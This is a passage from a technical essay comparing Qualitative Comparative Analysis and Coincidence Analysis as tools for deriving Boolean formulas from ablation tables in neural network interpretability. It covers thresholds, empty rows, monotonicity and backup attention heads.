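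Baumgartner and Ambühl also found a table in which A\*B has a consistency of 0.78 although every complete row has a consistency below 0.75, so CNA finds a formula and QCA doesn't. This depends on fuzzy factors. In an ablation table, where each component is either intact or ablated, the consistency of A\*B is a weighted average of the consistencies of the rows it covers, so it can't reach 0.75 if every row is below 0.75.

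CNA has the opposite weakness. For noisy data, Baumgartner and Ambühl suggest thresholds of 0.8 or 0.75. On the complete, noise-free table of the four-component example, 0.8 for both thresholds still gives only the correct formula. At 0.75, A\*C passes as a sufficient combination, and so do A\*D, B\*C and B\*D. CNA then accepts several wrong formulas alongside the right one, including

A\*B + A\*C + B\*C ↔ Y

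This formula has a consistency of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.86. It implies that any two of A, B and C are enough, and it omits D. The correct formula is simpler and fits better, so it would rank higher in CNA's output, but an analyst who did not know the answer would still see the others as acceptable alternatives. QCA is unaffected because each row has a consistency of either 1 or 0 and keeps the same label at any cut-off in between.

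A lower coverage threshold can also make CNA miss a pathway. Suppose a network has six components and the formula A\*B + C\*D\*E\*F ↔ Y. Y occurs in 19 of the 64 rows, and A\*B accounts for 16 of them, a coverage of 0.84. With a coverage threshold of 0.8, CNA returns A\*B ↔ Y and stops, even if the data have no noise. QCA would find both pathways because its formula must cover every positive row.

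Coverage is particularly misleading here because it depends on which ablations the experimenter ran. In a complete table, a pathway with two components is intact in a quarter of the rows and one with four components in a sixteenth, so longer pathways have lower coverage regardless of how much the network relies on them. If the experimenter had run more rows with A or B ablated, C\*D\*E\*F would have had higher coverage in the same network.

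A sensible compromise for ablation data is to repeat each configuration, decide whether its row is positive or negative, and then run CNA on the results with both thresholds at 1. If the table is complete, QCA and CNA should then give the same formula.

### Tests on known formulas

Baumgartner and Ambühl also compared the methods on simulated data, using 48 types of test, each with 30 to 50 randomly chosen formulas containing three or four causes and one outcome. Some data sets included an irrelevant factor, omitted a real cause, lacked many possible configurations, contained cases that contradicted the formula, or combined several of these defects. A result counted as correct if the method returned no formula or if at least one of the formulas it returned was a submodel of the true one.

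Both methods were always correct when no cause was missing from the table and no case contradicted the formula. This held even after Baumgartner and Ambühl removed half of the configurations, or 80 per cent for factors with more than two values. With worse data, CNA was correct as often as QCA in some types of test and considerably more often in others.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring. CNA often returned nothing when the data were poor, which counted as correct, while QCA usually returned a single formula. CNA also tended to return several formulas for poor yes-or-no data, which gave it more chances to include a correct one. But the scoring can't explain the whole advantage, because CNA recovered the *complete* formula significantly more often in six types of test and did about as well as QCA in the rest. Baumgartner and Ambühl attribute much of the difference to QCA's failure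 to remove irrelevant factors from noisy data.

It is unclear how much of this applies to ablation experiments. In the simulations with a missing cause, that cause varied unnoticed, whereas an ablated network's unlisted components stay fixed or respond only to the ablations. A clean ablation table more closely resembles the tests in which both methods were always correct. The formulas were also small, and Baumgartner, who co-wrote the paper, invented CNA. He and his coauthor caution that the results do not apply to CCubes, so we can infer little from the comparison about QCA software with different settings for that algorithm.

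Fu (2024), in *SCPQCA*, compared QCA and CNA with a new method, using one planted formula with four pathways:

a\*b + C\*D + a\*c\*e + B\*D\*F

Without noise, QCA found all four planted pathways. CNA missed B\*D\*F and found the other three, with a coverage of 0.91. This would be expected if the coverage threshold was below 1, because CNA stops as soon as a formula passes it. At the highest noise level, CNA again found three of the four pathways, this time missing a\*c\*e. QCA returned five terms plus a choice among four more, and none of them exactly matched a planted pathway. This is only one example, and Fu designed the competing method, but the errors fit how the two procedures work. CNA dropped pathways that added little coverage, and QCA added unnecessary factors when noise changed the labels of individual rows.

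### How large a circuit the search can handle

By default, CNA allows up to three factor values per combination, four combinations per formula and ten factor values altogether. Many, but not all, of the structures discussed so far exceed these limits.

| Structure | Combinations × length | Total factor values | Within the default limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| the four-component example | 2 × 2 | 4 | yes |
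| the three core IOI edges | 3 × 2 | 6 | yes |
| four separate pathways of three components | 4 × 3 | 12 | no |
| three separate pathways of four components | 3 × 4 | 12 | no |
| eleven heads, any one of which is enough | 11 × 1 | 11 | no |
| the 12-component sum with a cut-off of six | 924 × 6 | 5,544 | no |

The eleven-head formula is hypothetical. It would result if each of GPT-2 small's three main name movers and eight documented backups could perform IOI without the others.

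Within its limits, the search is fast. Baumgartner and Ambühl's guide includes a simulated data set with 50 factors, 1,191 cases, 20 per cent noise and most of the possible configurations missing. CNA recovered the complete structure behind two outcomes in 15 to 20 seconds. With at most two factor values per combination and three combinations per formula, it took less than a second but found only half of the structure.

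The number of combinations to test grows quickly with their length. With 50 possible causes, there are 161,800 combinations of up to three factor values. Allowing four adds about 3.7 million, and allowing five adds another 68 million. The analyst can reduce these numbers by skipping any combination that contains one that has already passed, but this does not help with a long pathway, because none of the shorter combinations within it pass. If the behaviour is monotone, excluding ablated components leaves only 230,300 combinations of four to test.

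When the limits are too low, CNA may return nothing, which looks the same as a failure caused by noise. For one of the guide's data sets, CNA finds no formula with the default limits but finds two when the limits are raised to five combinations and 12 factor values. Baumgartner and Ambühl therefore recommend raising the limits before lowering the thresholds. This order is especially important for a network, because lowering the coverage threshold first could produce a formula that contains only the short pathways.

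The software can also list the minimally sufficient combinations without trying to join them into formulas. This is the least demanding part of the analysis, and one study in the guide used it on 73 factors to decide which ones to examine further. If the table is complete and the behaviour is monotone, the analyst can get the formula by joining all the listed combinations with "or", because the formula has to include every one of them, as shown in the argument about prime implicants. This removes the limit on the number of pathways, but not the computation needed to search for long ones.

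The *QCA* package's manual page, *minimize*, lists options that save time by limiting the number of prime implicants considered, stopping once longer ones no longer help to cover the positive rows, or returning only the first minimal solution. Returning only the first solution is risky when the aim is to find redundancy, because it can hide other formulas that fit equally well.

For small groups of components, the computing time for the search is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Yavuz has already run complete tables for 12 components. A complete table needs about a million ablations per prompt for 20 components, and about 1.1 quadrillion for 50. CNA can search for short pathways among 50 factors in seconds, but only in a table that leaves out nearly all of the possible ablations.

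Long pathways are a more basic problem, because CNA searches by testing combinations of increasing length. Each of the two nearly separate IOI circuits in GPT-2 small has more than 1,100 edges. If most of those edges are necessary, a minimally sufficient combination would contain hundreds of them, far too many for CNA to find this way. The analyst would first have to group the edges into a few blocks and treat each block as one factor. The formula would then show which blocks can replace one another, as long as no block combined parts of different pathways.

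## Ablation combinations that were never run

An analyst who studies more than about 20 components usually has to leave most of the table's rows empty. When configurations that could occur are missing from the data, QCA researchers call this *limited diversity*, and the CNA literature calls it *fragmentation*. Both methods still return a formula, but in a redundant network that formula can depend heavily on how the method treats the empty rows.

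In *Limited diversity and QCA solution types*, Glaesser (2022) gives several reasons why rows stay empty in social research. Some combinations are logically impossible, others never occur because one condition depends on another, and sometimes the sample is too small. An experimenter can overwrite any set of components in a network, so only a version of the last reason applies there, which is that the experimenter can only do a limited number of runs.

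### Three ways to treat an empty row

Ragin and Sonnett (2004), in *Between Complexity and Parsimony*, explain the problem with 19 imaginary countries.

| Strong unions (U) | Strong left parties (L) | Generous welfare state (G) | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 6 |
| yes | no | no | 8 |
| no | no | no | 5 |
| no | yes | unknown | 0 |

No country has strong left parties without strong unions, so the data can't show whether strong left parties are enough by themselves for a generous welfare state or need strong unions as well. That depends on whether a country with strong left parties but without strong unions would have a generous welfare state.

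QCA's *conservative* solution, also called the complex solution, treats the missing country as lacking the outcome. This gives L\*U → G, where → means "is sufficient for". The *parsimonious* solution assigns the missing country whichever outcome makes the formula simpler, which here gives L → G.

The *intermediate* solution fills an empty row only if the researcher can defend the assumption. The researcher first states whether each condition should help or hinder the outcome (a directional expectation). Adding a helpful condition to a combination that already produces the outcome is an "easy" counterfactual, and removing one is a "difficult" one. The intermediate solution allows only easy counterfactuals. A researcher who expects strong unions to help could reach L → G only by assuming that the outcome would still occur without them, which is a difficult counterfactual, so the intermediate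 solution here is also L\*U → G.

Schneider and Wagemann proposed a stricter procedure that forbids assumptions contradicting a necessary condition found in the data. All six generous welfare states have strong unions, so the procedure would count strong unions as necessary and require the missing country to be a "no". Cooper and Glaesser criticise this procedure in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity*. Glaesser objects that such a condition is necessary only if the empty rows can never contain cases, yet the procedure uses it to decide what would happen in those rows.

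CNA makes no assumptions about empty rows, and its answer is often the same as QCA's parsimonious solution.

### The six runs of a typical study

Suppose an experimenter tests the four-component example in the usual way, with one run for the intact network, one for each single ablation and one with all four components ablated. Y occurs in the first five runs and is absent in the last. The other ten rows, for the six pair ablations and the four triple ablations, are empty.

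For the conservative solution, QCA treats those ten rows as negative and merges the five positive ones. The intact row, A\*B\*C\*D, merges with a\*B\*C\*D to give B\*C\*D, and it merges with the other three single ablations in the same way. No two of the resulting terms contain the same factors, so merging stops:

A\*B\*C + A\*B\*D + A\*C\*D + B\*C\*D ↔ Y

In words, Y occurs when any three of the four components are intact.

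For the parsimonious solution, a term only has to avoid the one row without Y, in which everything is ablated. A does that by itself, and so do B, C and D. A covers four of the five positive rows but misses the run in which A was ablated. The formula therefore needs a second term, and B, C or D will do. The same argument works from any starting component, so there are six formulas, one for each pair:

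A + B, A + C, A + D, B + C, B + D, C + D

Each of the six formulas has a consistency and a coverage of 1. CNA returns the same six when both thresholds are set to 1. With a coverage threshold of 0.8, it would stop even earlier, at A ↔ Y and three more formulas like it.

Four of the six formulas are submodels of the true formula, in Baumgartner and Ambühl's sense, so they are correct but incomplete. A + B and C + D are wrong because each treats two parts of one pathway as separate pathways. The six runs provide no evidence for the four correct formulas over the two wrong ones.

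All six formulas make wrong predictions about new ablations. For example, A + C ↔ Y implies that A is enough for Y with everything else ablated, which is false. Two more runs would refute the whole list. Ablating A and C stops Y although B and D are intact, which rules out every formula except A + C ↔ Y. Ablating B and D also stops Y, which rules out A + C ↔ Y because A and C are intact.

The conservative formula has the opposite fault. Each of its terms is sufficient for Y, since Y occurs whenever three components are intact. But the formula implies that Y stops when any two components are gone, although the network can lose both A and B and still produce Y. It also puts C on the same pathway as A and B.

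The intermediate solution doesn't help either, because here it is the same as the conservative one. An interpretability researcher could often defend the expectation that intact components help, but every empty row has more components ablated than any positive row. Filling one in with a "yes" would mean assuming that the behavior survives the loss of a helpful component, which that expectation doesn't support.

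Even if we assume that the behaviour is monotone, 113 formulas still agree with all six runs. They include the true formula, the conservative formula, all six parsimonious formulas and "any two of the four".

### Adding the pair ablations

Suppose the experimenter also runs the six pair ablations. Y still occurs when A and B are ablated together, and when C and D are, but not in the other four runs. Twelve of the sixteen rows now have a result.

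Take the row A\*B\*C\*d, in which only D is ablated and Y occurs. Y stops if the experimenter ablates A as well, so any term that covers this row has to include A. Y also stops if the experimenter ablates B instead, so the term has to include B. It needs nothing else, because Y occurred in every run with A and B intact. The row a\*B\*C\*D requires C\*D for the same reason. Together A\*B and C\*D cover all seven positive rows, so the only possible formula is

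A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y

Terms such as A\*c\*d also fit the data, because nobody has run A by itself. They are not in the formula because A\*B already covers every positive row that A\*c\*d covers.

The conservative and parsimonious solutions are now identical, which suggests, but does not prove, that the empty rows no longer matter much. If A alone produced Y but A with C intact did not, neither solution would show it, and only monotonicity rules this out.

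If the behaviour is monotone, the six pair ablations are enough without the usual six runs. Y occurs with only A and B intact, so it must occur when C or D is intact as well. Y is absent with only A and C intact, so it must be absent with A alone or C alone. Applying this reasoning to all six pairs fills in the whole table. The usual six runs take the same compute but leave 113 candidates.

Without the directional expectation, QCA's parsimonious solution for the six pair ablations consists of four formulas. One of them, a\*b + c\*d ↔ Y, would mean that ablating components causes the behaviour.

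### One empty row in a bottleneck

A shared bottleneck S with two substitutes A and B, written S\*A + S\*B ↔ Y, seemed more likely in language models than two separate pathways, and it is easier to find. The usual runs are the intact network, the three single ablations and the complete ablation. Y still occurs when A or B alone is ablated, but not when S is.

The parsimonious solution, S ↔ Y, correctly identifies the bottleneck but omits A and B, so it doesn't show the redundancy. The conservative solution, S\*A + S\*B ↔ Y, is correct, but only by luck, because the five runs would have come out the same if S alone had been enough, and the conservative solution would then have been wrong.

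Ablating A and B together while keeping S intact would decide between them. Ragin and Sonnett's missing country poses the same problem, with left parties in the role of S. A political scientist can only argue about what would happen in that country, but an experimenter can run the missing ablation.

### How many components have to go at once

If a behaviour has r separate pathways, ablating fewer than r components always leaves at least one pathway whole, so the behaviour survives. To stop it, the experimenter must ablate at least one component from each pathway in the same run.

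Until then, the number of equally good formulas can be very large. If ablating any one of GPT-2 small's 144 heads didn't stop a behaviour but ablating all of them did, the parsimonious solution would consist of 10,296 formulas, one for each pair of heads. If ablating any pair didn't stop it either, there would be 487,344 formulas, one for each set of three. At every stage, the number of formulas equals the number of ablations to run in the next round.

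| Components in the table | Pair ablations | Triple ablations |
|---|---|---|
| 12 neurons | 66 | 220 |
| 144 heads of GPT-2 small | 10,296 | 487,344 |
| 1,000 learned features | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 32,500 edges of GPT-2 small | 528 million | 5.7 trillion |
| 229,376 neurons | 26.3 billion | 2.0 quadrillion |

The figure of 1,000 features is a round number for a feature-level circuit, and 229,376 is the smallest number of MLP neurons in the models that Li and Subramani studied. All counts are for one prompt. With 100 prompts and an assumed speed of 1,000 runs per second, ablating every pair of GPT-2 small's heads would take 17 minutes, every triple 13.5 hours, and every set of four about 20 days.

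Ablating every pair is realistic for the attention heads of a small model. For features, it is realistic only after a search has cut the candidates to perhaps a few thousand, and for edges or neurons it is unrealistic without a much shorter list.

Very few of these runs would be informative. If two separate pathways each consisted of three heads, with all other heads irrelevant, only nine of the 10,296 pairs would stop the behaviour when ablated. An experimenter who ran 1,000 random pairs would have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one of the nine. With three such pathways, 27 of the 487,344 triples would stop it, or about one in 18,000.

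Backups can require even larger ablations. If each of the eleven documented name movers and backups in GPT-2 small could do IOI alone, only ablating all eleven would stop the behaviour. There are more than 9 quadrillion sets of eleven heads in the model, so nobody could find the right one by trying them all.

### The dispute over missing cases

Political scientists and sociologists have argued for two decades about whether to trust QCA's results, and much of the argument concerns cases nobody has observed. In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis vis-à-vis Regression*, Seawright (2005) asked how many untestable or hard-to-test assumptions a reader must accept before believing a QCA result.

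In *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective*, Lucas and Szatrowski (2014) tested QCA on simulated data and concluded that it was "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions" (quoted by Rohlfing). Rohlfing also mentions a "notorious mistake" in their first simulation. *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014), one of the replies in the same journal, objected that Lucas and Szatrowski had misunderstood the method and defended its ability to reveal alternative routes to an outcome.

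Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a correct answer. Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, notes that most earlier simulations gave no credit for submodels, so they may have made QCA look worse than it is. In the four-component example, A + C counts as correct only if submodels get credit, and even then it would mislead anyone who used it to predict the result of an ablation.

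QCA's defenders also disagree about which solution type to use. Baumgartner argued in *Parsimony and Causality* (2014) that only maximally parsimonious formulas reflect causal structure. In 2020 Baumgartner and Alrik Thiem tested the solution types on error-free data from one planted structure, with some configurations missing, and favoured the parsimonious solution. Adrian Duşa used the same structure and favoured the intermediate solution. Ragin sees the conservative and parsimonious solutions as two ends of a continuum, both rooted in evidence. By 2017 some reviewers were rejecting manuscripts because of their solution type, and a statement on the practice from COMPASSS (2017), a network of QCA researchers, led to further argument.

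Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, ran a much broader test. He drew 1,000 random structures with up to five causes, built the complete table of 32 configurations for each, and removed 6, 28 or 50 per cent of the configurations at random. Some versions of the data also contained errors. He then checked whether each term in QCA's formulas was *robustly sufficient* and whether it was *minimal*. A term was robustly sufficient if the outcome always occurred with it in the complete, error-free table, and minimal if no smaller part of it was also robustly sufficient.

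In the error-free yes-or-no data, 75 per cent of the parsimonious terms met both requirements, compared with about 60 per cent of the intermediate terms and 28 per cent of the conservative ones. The order reversed when Baumgartner dropped the minimality requirement. Across all the yes-or-no data, including those with errors, 83 per cent of the conservative terms were robustly sufficient, compared with 63 per cent of the parsimonious ones. Unsimplified rows from the table had the highest rate, at 88 per cent. The political scientist David Collier had already suggested that researchers read the table itself instead of using the algorithms.

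The two sides of the dispute want different things. Someone who needs a set of components that will reliably preserve a behaviour should prefer the conservative solution. Someone who wants to know which components belong together needs minimal terms, and finding those requires running more of the ablation combinations. In Baumgartner's tests, the success rate for minimal terms roughly halved when the share of missing combinations rose from 6 per cent to 28 or 50 per cent.

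But the averages are too optimistic for a typical ablation study. In the four-component example with the usual six runs, every conservative term is robustly sufficient but none is minimal, and no parsimonious term is robustly sufficient. The experimenter has left out 62.5 per cent of the rows, more than Baumgartner ever removed. More importantly, the missing rows are not random, because they include every pair ablation, the runs that could have revealed the two pathways.

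### A real table with rows removed

Glaesser did a similar test on real data from 149 German pupils who started at the most basic type of secondary school. The outcome was whether they went on to earn a higher qualification. The conditions were a primary-school recommendation for a higher type of school (R), a parent with at least an intermediate school qualification (E), a parent in a professional or managerial job (J), and being female (F). All sixteen configurations occurred, so the result from the complete data was available for comparison. Glaesser then treated the nine configurations with fewer than ten pupils as unobserved.

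| Solution | Combinations sufficient for the higher qualification |
|---|---|
| all sixteen rows | R\*E\*J + R\*E\*F |
| conservative | R\*E\*J\*f + R\*E\*j\*F |
| parsimonious | J + R\*F |
| intermediate | R\*E\*J + R\*E\*F |

The full answer has the same shape as S\*A + S\*B, with R and E together as the bottleneck. The parsimonious solution drops E and treats a parent's job as enough by itself, but in the rows Glaesser had hidden, only 15 of the 31 pupils with such a parent earned the higher qualification.

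The intermediate solution recovered the full answer because Glaesser had guessed correctly that R, E and J would help. When she instead assumed that a recommendation for the most basic school would help, R disappeared from one of the two pathways. She got the conservative solution again when she assumed only that boys would do better.

The right expectation is easier to guess for a network, because an intact component usually helps or does nothing. Negative name movers are an exception, and an analyst who overlooks them will fill in some rows wrongly. But the analyst can check the guess by running a few of the ablations it was meant to replace.

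### Why an experimenter is better placed

QCA is sensitive both to missing configurations and to errors in the data. Arel-Bundock calls this a "double bind" because small data sets lack many configurations, while large ones are more likely to contain errors. He surveyed 199 published QCA studies and found that half had fewer than 63 cases. In his simulations, which used a simple structure with four causes, QCA was unlikely to recover the whole structure from fewer than about 70 cases. When some configurations were more common than others, it typically needed more than 300.

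Most of that difficulty comes from waiting for the right cases to turn up. Even if all sixteen configurations are equally common, a researcher who draws cases at random needs 54 on average to see them all, whereas an experimenter who can choose the configurations needs only sixteen. More runs can still bring more errors, but the experimenter can repeat any run that looks doubtful.

Ragin and Sonnett describe the ideal comparison as two cases that differ in only one condition. The ideal evidence that four conditions together produced the Nordic welfare states would be four countries that each lack just one of those conditions and have no generous welfare state. Such countries are rarely available, and social scientists "cannot create" them, so they have to imagine what would happen in them.

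Interpretability researchers can create such cases with single ablations, but comparing them reveals a component's contribution only if no second pathway is active. In the four-component example, all four matched cases still show Y. To reveal A's contribution, researchers must ablate C or D in both runs. They therefore gain little from being able to create cases if they create only the ones a comparative political scientist would have looked for.

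### Choosing which ablations to run

For monotone behaviour, one run can make many others unnecessary. If the behaviour survives the ablation of 72 heads together, it will survive every smaller ablation within that group, including all 2,556 pairs. Likewise, if the behaviour is absent with only 100 heads intact, no subset of those 100 is sufficient. Successful circuit searches already provide some runs of the first type, since each one ends with a small sufficient set intact and everything else ablated. An experimenter can reuse these results if the baseline and prompts are the same.

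A simple plan for the remaining runs is to ablate components at random. Whether this reveals A depends on how often A's partner is intact while the other pathway is broken. In the four-component example, if the experimenter ablates each component with probability q, the share of such runs is

(1 − q) × (1 − (1 − q)²)

This is 38 per cent when q is one half, close to the maximum, but only 9 per cent when q is 5 per cent. Lower ablation rates work better for longer pathways, because more partners have to stay intact. With two pathways of four components each, the best ablation rate is about 19 per cent. Nobody knows beforehand how long the pathways are, so it is sensible to use several rates.

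Components that every pathway needs cause more trouble. Suppose the network also has 20 of them. An informative run must leave all 20 intact, so even at the best ablation rate, about 4 per cent, only 3 per cent of runs reveal anything about A. Single ablations identify these components directly. The experimenter can then keep them intact and randomise only the rest, which brings the share of informative runs back up to 38 per cent.

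Using single ablations to choose which components to study is much riskier. An analyst who can include only 12 of 144 heads as factors might pick the 12 with the largest individual effects. In the four-component example, every effect is zero, so the ranking would be arbitrary. In S\*A + S\*B, the ranking would select S and drop A and B, so even a complete table of the selected components would show no redundancy. This screening tends to drop the redundant components that the analysis is meant to find, because a component with a better substitute has a smaller effect when ablated alone.

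Estimates of single effects have the same weakness. Yavuz's complete tables relied on both kinds of selection, so they may leave out the neurons that mattered most for redundancy.

The ranking in *Conditional Co-Ablation* is a better screen than ordinary single ablation because it identified GPT-2 small's backup heads far more reliably. With the three main name movers ablated, ablating each remaining head in turn takes 141 runs per prompt, compared with 10,296 for every pair of heads.

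But the experimenter first has to know which heads to remove, and the main heads were visible only because their backups were imperfect. In the four-component example no component stands out, so the experimenter would have to pick one at random. Ablating A and then testing the others reveals C and D, and ablating C first reveals A and B. In a model with 144 heads, most starting choices would reveal nothing, and trying them all would mean ablating every pair.

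Random ablations can help choose the starting points. The experimenter can rank components by how strongly their presence is associated with Y over many runs, then run a complete table for the top 10 or 12. This can still miss members of long pathways, whose association with Y is weaker, and components that help in some combinations but hinder in others. Adding a few randomly chosen components to the shortlist would give some idea of how much the ranking misses.

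Once the experimenter has a shortlist of components, an ablation is worth running if the competing formulas predict different results for it. This was true of the two runs that together refuted all six formulas in the four-component example. If the budget runs out before all such runs are done, the experimenter should report the largest number of components ablated together. For instance, if the behaviour survived every single and pair ablation on the shortlist, stopping it would take at least three of those components, but there could still be any number of pathways.

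## Formulas that fit equally well, and mechanisms that share a formula

Running every ablation on a shortlist removes the ambiguity that comes from empty rows, but two formulas can still fit the complete table equally well, even without noise. Even when only one formula fits, different mechanisms inside the network can produce it.

### Two formulas for one complete table

Baumgartner and Ambühl give an example with three factors. With the outcome renamed Y, the two formulas are

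a\*B + A\*b + A\*C ↔ Y

a\*B + A\*b + B\*C ↔ Y

In a network, this could mean that A and B can each produce the behaviour alone but interfere with each other when C is ablated. Y occurs in five of the eight rows. Four of these have exactly one of A and B intact, so a\*B and A\*b cover them. The fifth has all three components intact and needs another term. Either A\*C or B\*C can cover it, because Y occurs whenever C is intact along with A or B.

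The formulas differ in whether C works with A or with B, but they predict the same result for every possible ablation of the three components. More ablations of A, B and C therefore can't distinguish between them. The experimenter would need to add new factors, such as the separate connections between C and the other two.

Baumgartner and Ambühl recommend reading such a list as "one of these is right" and treating whatever the formulas share as established. Here, a\*B and A\*b are definitely causes of Y, and C matters in combination with either A or B. For one of their real data sets, CNA found eight formulas that all contained the same two single-factor causes, so this result is useful even if nobody can choose among the eight.

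Other lists are too long to be useful. For a real data set with nine factors, CNA quickly found 416 formulas with its default limits. When Baumgartner and Ambühl allowed four factor values per combination instead of three, it found 2,860, and with still wider limits it did not finish in a reasonable time. They consider such a result no better than finding nothing. There are so many formulas because the data set lacks many configurations and because the analysis treated every factor as a possible outcome, which multiplied the alternatives for one outcome by those for the others. An ablation table with Y as its only outcome avoids this multiplication.

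An analyst can shorten a list of equally well-fitting formulas by preferring those that predict few configurations absent from the data, and then choosing the simplest. In another of the guide's examples, this reduced 14 formulas to two and then to one. Simpler formulas make fewer causal claims that could be wrong, but training may not have given the network the mechanism with the shortest formula.

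Readers of a study may never learn that other formulas fit the data equally well. The CNA software prints only five formulas unless the analyst requests more. In *A Reproduction Analysis of 106 Articles Using Qualitative Comparative Analysis, 2016–2018*, Rohlfing, Königshofen and colleagues (2020) reproduced all the results of only 28 articles, and only five of those without extra input. They mention that rerunning an analysis can produce more formulas than the article reported, a problem Baumgartner and Thiem had discussed in 2017, but they don't count how often this happened. Researchers who follow COMPASSS's *RKKRS Reproduction checklist Version 1.0* (2023) have to state whether they reported every formula their data allow and, if not, how they chose. The same rule would be sensible for circuits, since an unreported formula could group the components into different pathways.

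### Why a monotone behaviour has only one formula

This kind of ambiguity can't occur if the table is complete and the behaviour is monotone, meaning that restoring a component never removes the behaviour. The proof has three steps.

1. *No term contains an ablated component.* Suppose that A\*c is sufficient for Y. Then Y occurs with A intact and everything else ablated, because that row satisfies A\*c. Restoring other components can't remove Y, so Y occurs whenever A is intact. The c is therefore redundant, and the same reasoning removes any other small letter.
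2. *Every minimal sufficient set has to be in the formula.* Take a minimal sufficient set S. As with A\*B when QCA merged its rows, a term that covers the row with only S intact can contain only members of S. It can't leave any of them out, or S wouldn't be minimal, so the term must be S itself.
3. *Nothing else can be in the formula.* Start from any row in which Y occurs and keep ablating components for as long as Y survives. The components left at the end form a minimal sufficient set, and its term covers the row you started from. The minimal sufficient sets therefore cover every positive row, and any further term would be redundant.

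For a monotone behaviour, the formula is the list of alternative pathways. *On Generating the Irredundant Conjunctive And Disjunctive Normal Forms* (Gurvich and Khachiyan, 1995) starts from the same fact about monotone functions and gives a way to find a missing entry when the lists of minimal sufficient sets and minimal blocking sets are incomplete.

### Components that work against the behaviour

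A component that only does harm breaks monotonicity but leaves the formula unique. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives an example in language models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters. The models read a text in which one name appears twice, and the correct answer is the other name. Writing the repeated name to the output does harm, and late in training some heads help by lowering that name's score. In the smallest model, the head that helped most directed 93 per cent of its attention to the second appearance of the repeated name.

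Suppose that W writes the repeated name, H suppresses it, and the model answers correctly unless W is intact and H is ablated. The formula is

H + w ↔ Y

With H ablated, restoring W removes Y, so the behaviour isn't monotone. But because W never helps produce Y, the analyst can redefine the factor as "W is ablated". The behaviour is then monotone in the new factors, and the proof applies again.

The formula can fail to be unique only if some component helps in some combinations and hinders in others. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that the same heads can support the answer in one task and oppose it in another. For example, ablating one head lowered the correct word's score in an antonym task, but in two rule-based tasks the head's own contribution counted against the correct answer.

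Pooling such tasks in one table can recreate the ambiguity from the three-factor example. Let P stand for a task that head H supports and p for a task that it opposes, and suppose that another component, M, can overrule H in the second task. The model then succeeds at the first task when H is intact, and at the second when H is ablated or M is intact. Two formulas fit:

H\*P + h\*p + M\*p ↔ Y

H\*P + h\*p + H\*M ↔ Y

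In the second formula, H\*M looks like a pathway that supports both tasks. Separate tables for the two tasks avoid this problem. They give H ↔ Y for the first task and h + M ↔ Y for the second, and each is the only formula for its table.

Components can also change roles within a single task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with a toy network of six components, relabelled A to F here. The network combines their outputs by XOR, so two identical outputs cancel. A outputs the correct answer, while B and C both output the same irrelevant bit. A works alone, fails when B is added, and works again when C is added too. Someone who starts with all three and tries removing each in turn will find that every removal breaks the circuit, and may conclude that all three are necessary, even though A works alone.

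Here the formula's terms no longer correspond to the pathways. A is a minimal sufficient set because it produces Y with everything else ablated. But A can't be a term by itself, because Y disappears when B is restored. This network has five minimal sufficient sets (A alone, and four pairs), but the formula derived from all 64 rows has eight terms, each fixing the state of five components. The formula is unique, but an analyst would be wrong to read its terms as eight pathways.

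Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds under a much stricter definition of a working circuit. The circuit must match the full network on every input in a range, even when the other components' activations are replaced with any that inputs from that range, or a wider one, can produce. Restoring a component then can't break the match, because its normal activation is one of the replacements the definition already covers.

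The proof also requires that any mixture of activations from two inputs could have come from a single input. Grant and colleagues' example of activations that fill a circle violates this requirement. Certification is also slow. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, certifying a circuit against all the replacement activations took about 12 minutes, while an ordinary search with zero ablation took a tenth of a second.

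In a language model, it is more practical to look for violations of monotonicity in the table itself. If Y is present in one row and absent in another that has the same components intact plus some more, the behaviour isn't monotone. A complete table reveals every violation among its factors. An incomplete one may miss some, so finding none doesn't establish that the behaviour is monotone.

### Backup heads and parallel heads

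Even a unique formula can leave the mechanism open. As a worked example, let A be a main head and C a backup that becomes active only when A is ablated. Let K mean that C is active, in the sense that it adds more than some chosen amount to the score of the correct answer. The mechanism is

a\*C ↔ K

A + K ↔ Y

Substituting the first line into the second gives A + a\*C ↔ Y. The a is redundant, because Y occurs anyway when A is intact, so this simplifies to

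A + C ↔ Y

Two heads that always work in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour, have the same formula as a head with a backup. So do two heads whose outputs are summed, if either output alone reaches the threshold. A table of ablations and behaviour is therefore not enough to distinguish what Mueller calls overdetermination, where both causes are active, from preemption, where one is active and the other is a backup.

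Recording K as a second outcome separates the backup from the parallel head.

| Components intact | Y | K if C is a backup | K if C works in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | yes | no | yes |
| A only | yes | no | no |
| C only | yes | yes | yes |
| neither | no | no | no |

The only difference is in the first row, where nothing is ablated. The formula for K is a\*C ↔ K for the backup and C ↔ K for the parallel head. QCA can find this with a second analysis, and CNA can include both outcomes in one. The experimenter doesn't need any new ablations, only a measurement of C's contribution during the runs already planned.

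For the backup, CNA would return two combined formulas:

(a\*C ↔ K)\*(A + K ↔ Y)

(a\*C ↔ K)\*(A + C ↔ Y)

Under the second formula, C affects Y by some route other than its activity. An attention head can affect the rest of the network only through its output, so an analyst can discard this formula if K captures what matters about that output. Real backups may always be slightly active, and then the answer also depends on where the analyst sets the cut-off for K.

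Another test is to hold C at its normal output while ablating A, as *Conditional Co-Ablation* did with the backups in GPT-2 small. The behaviour would continue if C were a parallel head, but would stop if C were a backup, because C would be held inactive.

The distinction doesn't affect predictions about which ablations stop the behaviour, because both mechanisms produce the same result for every combination of A and C. It does matter for understanding what the network does on ordinary inputs, and for monitoring a behaviour by watching the components that produce it. If C is a backup, watching it would reveal nothing about the behaviour while A is working.

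### Chains and common causes

Measurements of intermediate activity also bring an ambiguity of their own. If a later component, M, in the four-component example is active exactly when A and B are intact, CNA can return the chain given earlier, from A and B through M to Y. But a second combined formula fits too:

(A\*B ↔ M)\*(M + C\*D ↔ Y)

(A\*B ↔ M)\*(A\*B + C\*D ↔ Y)

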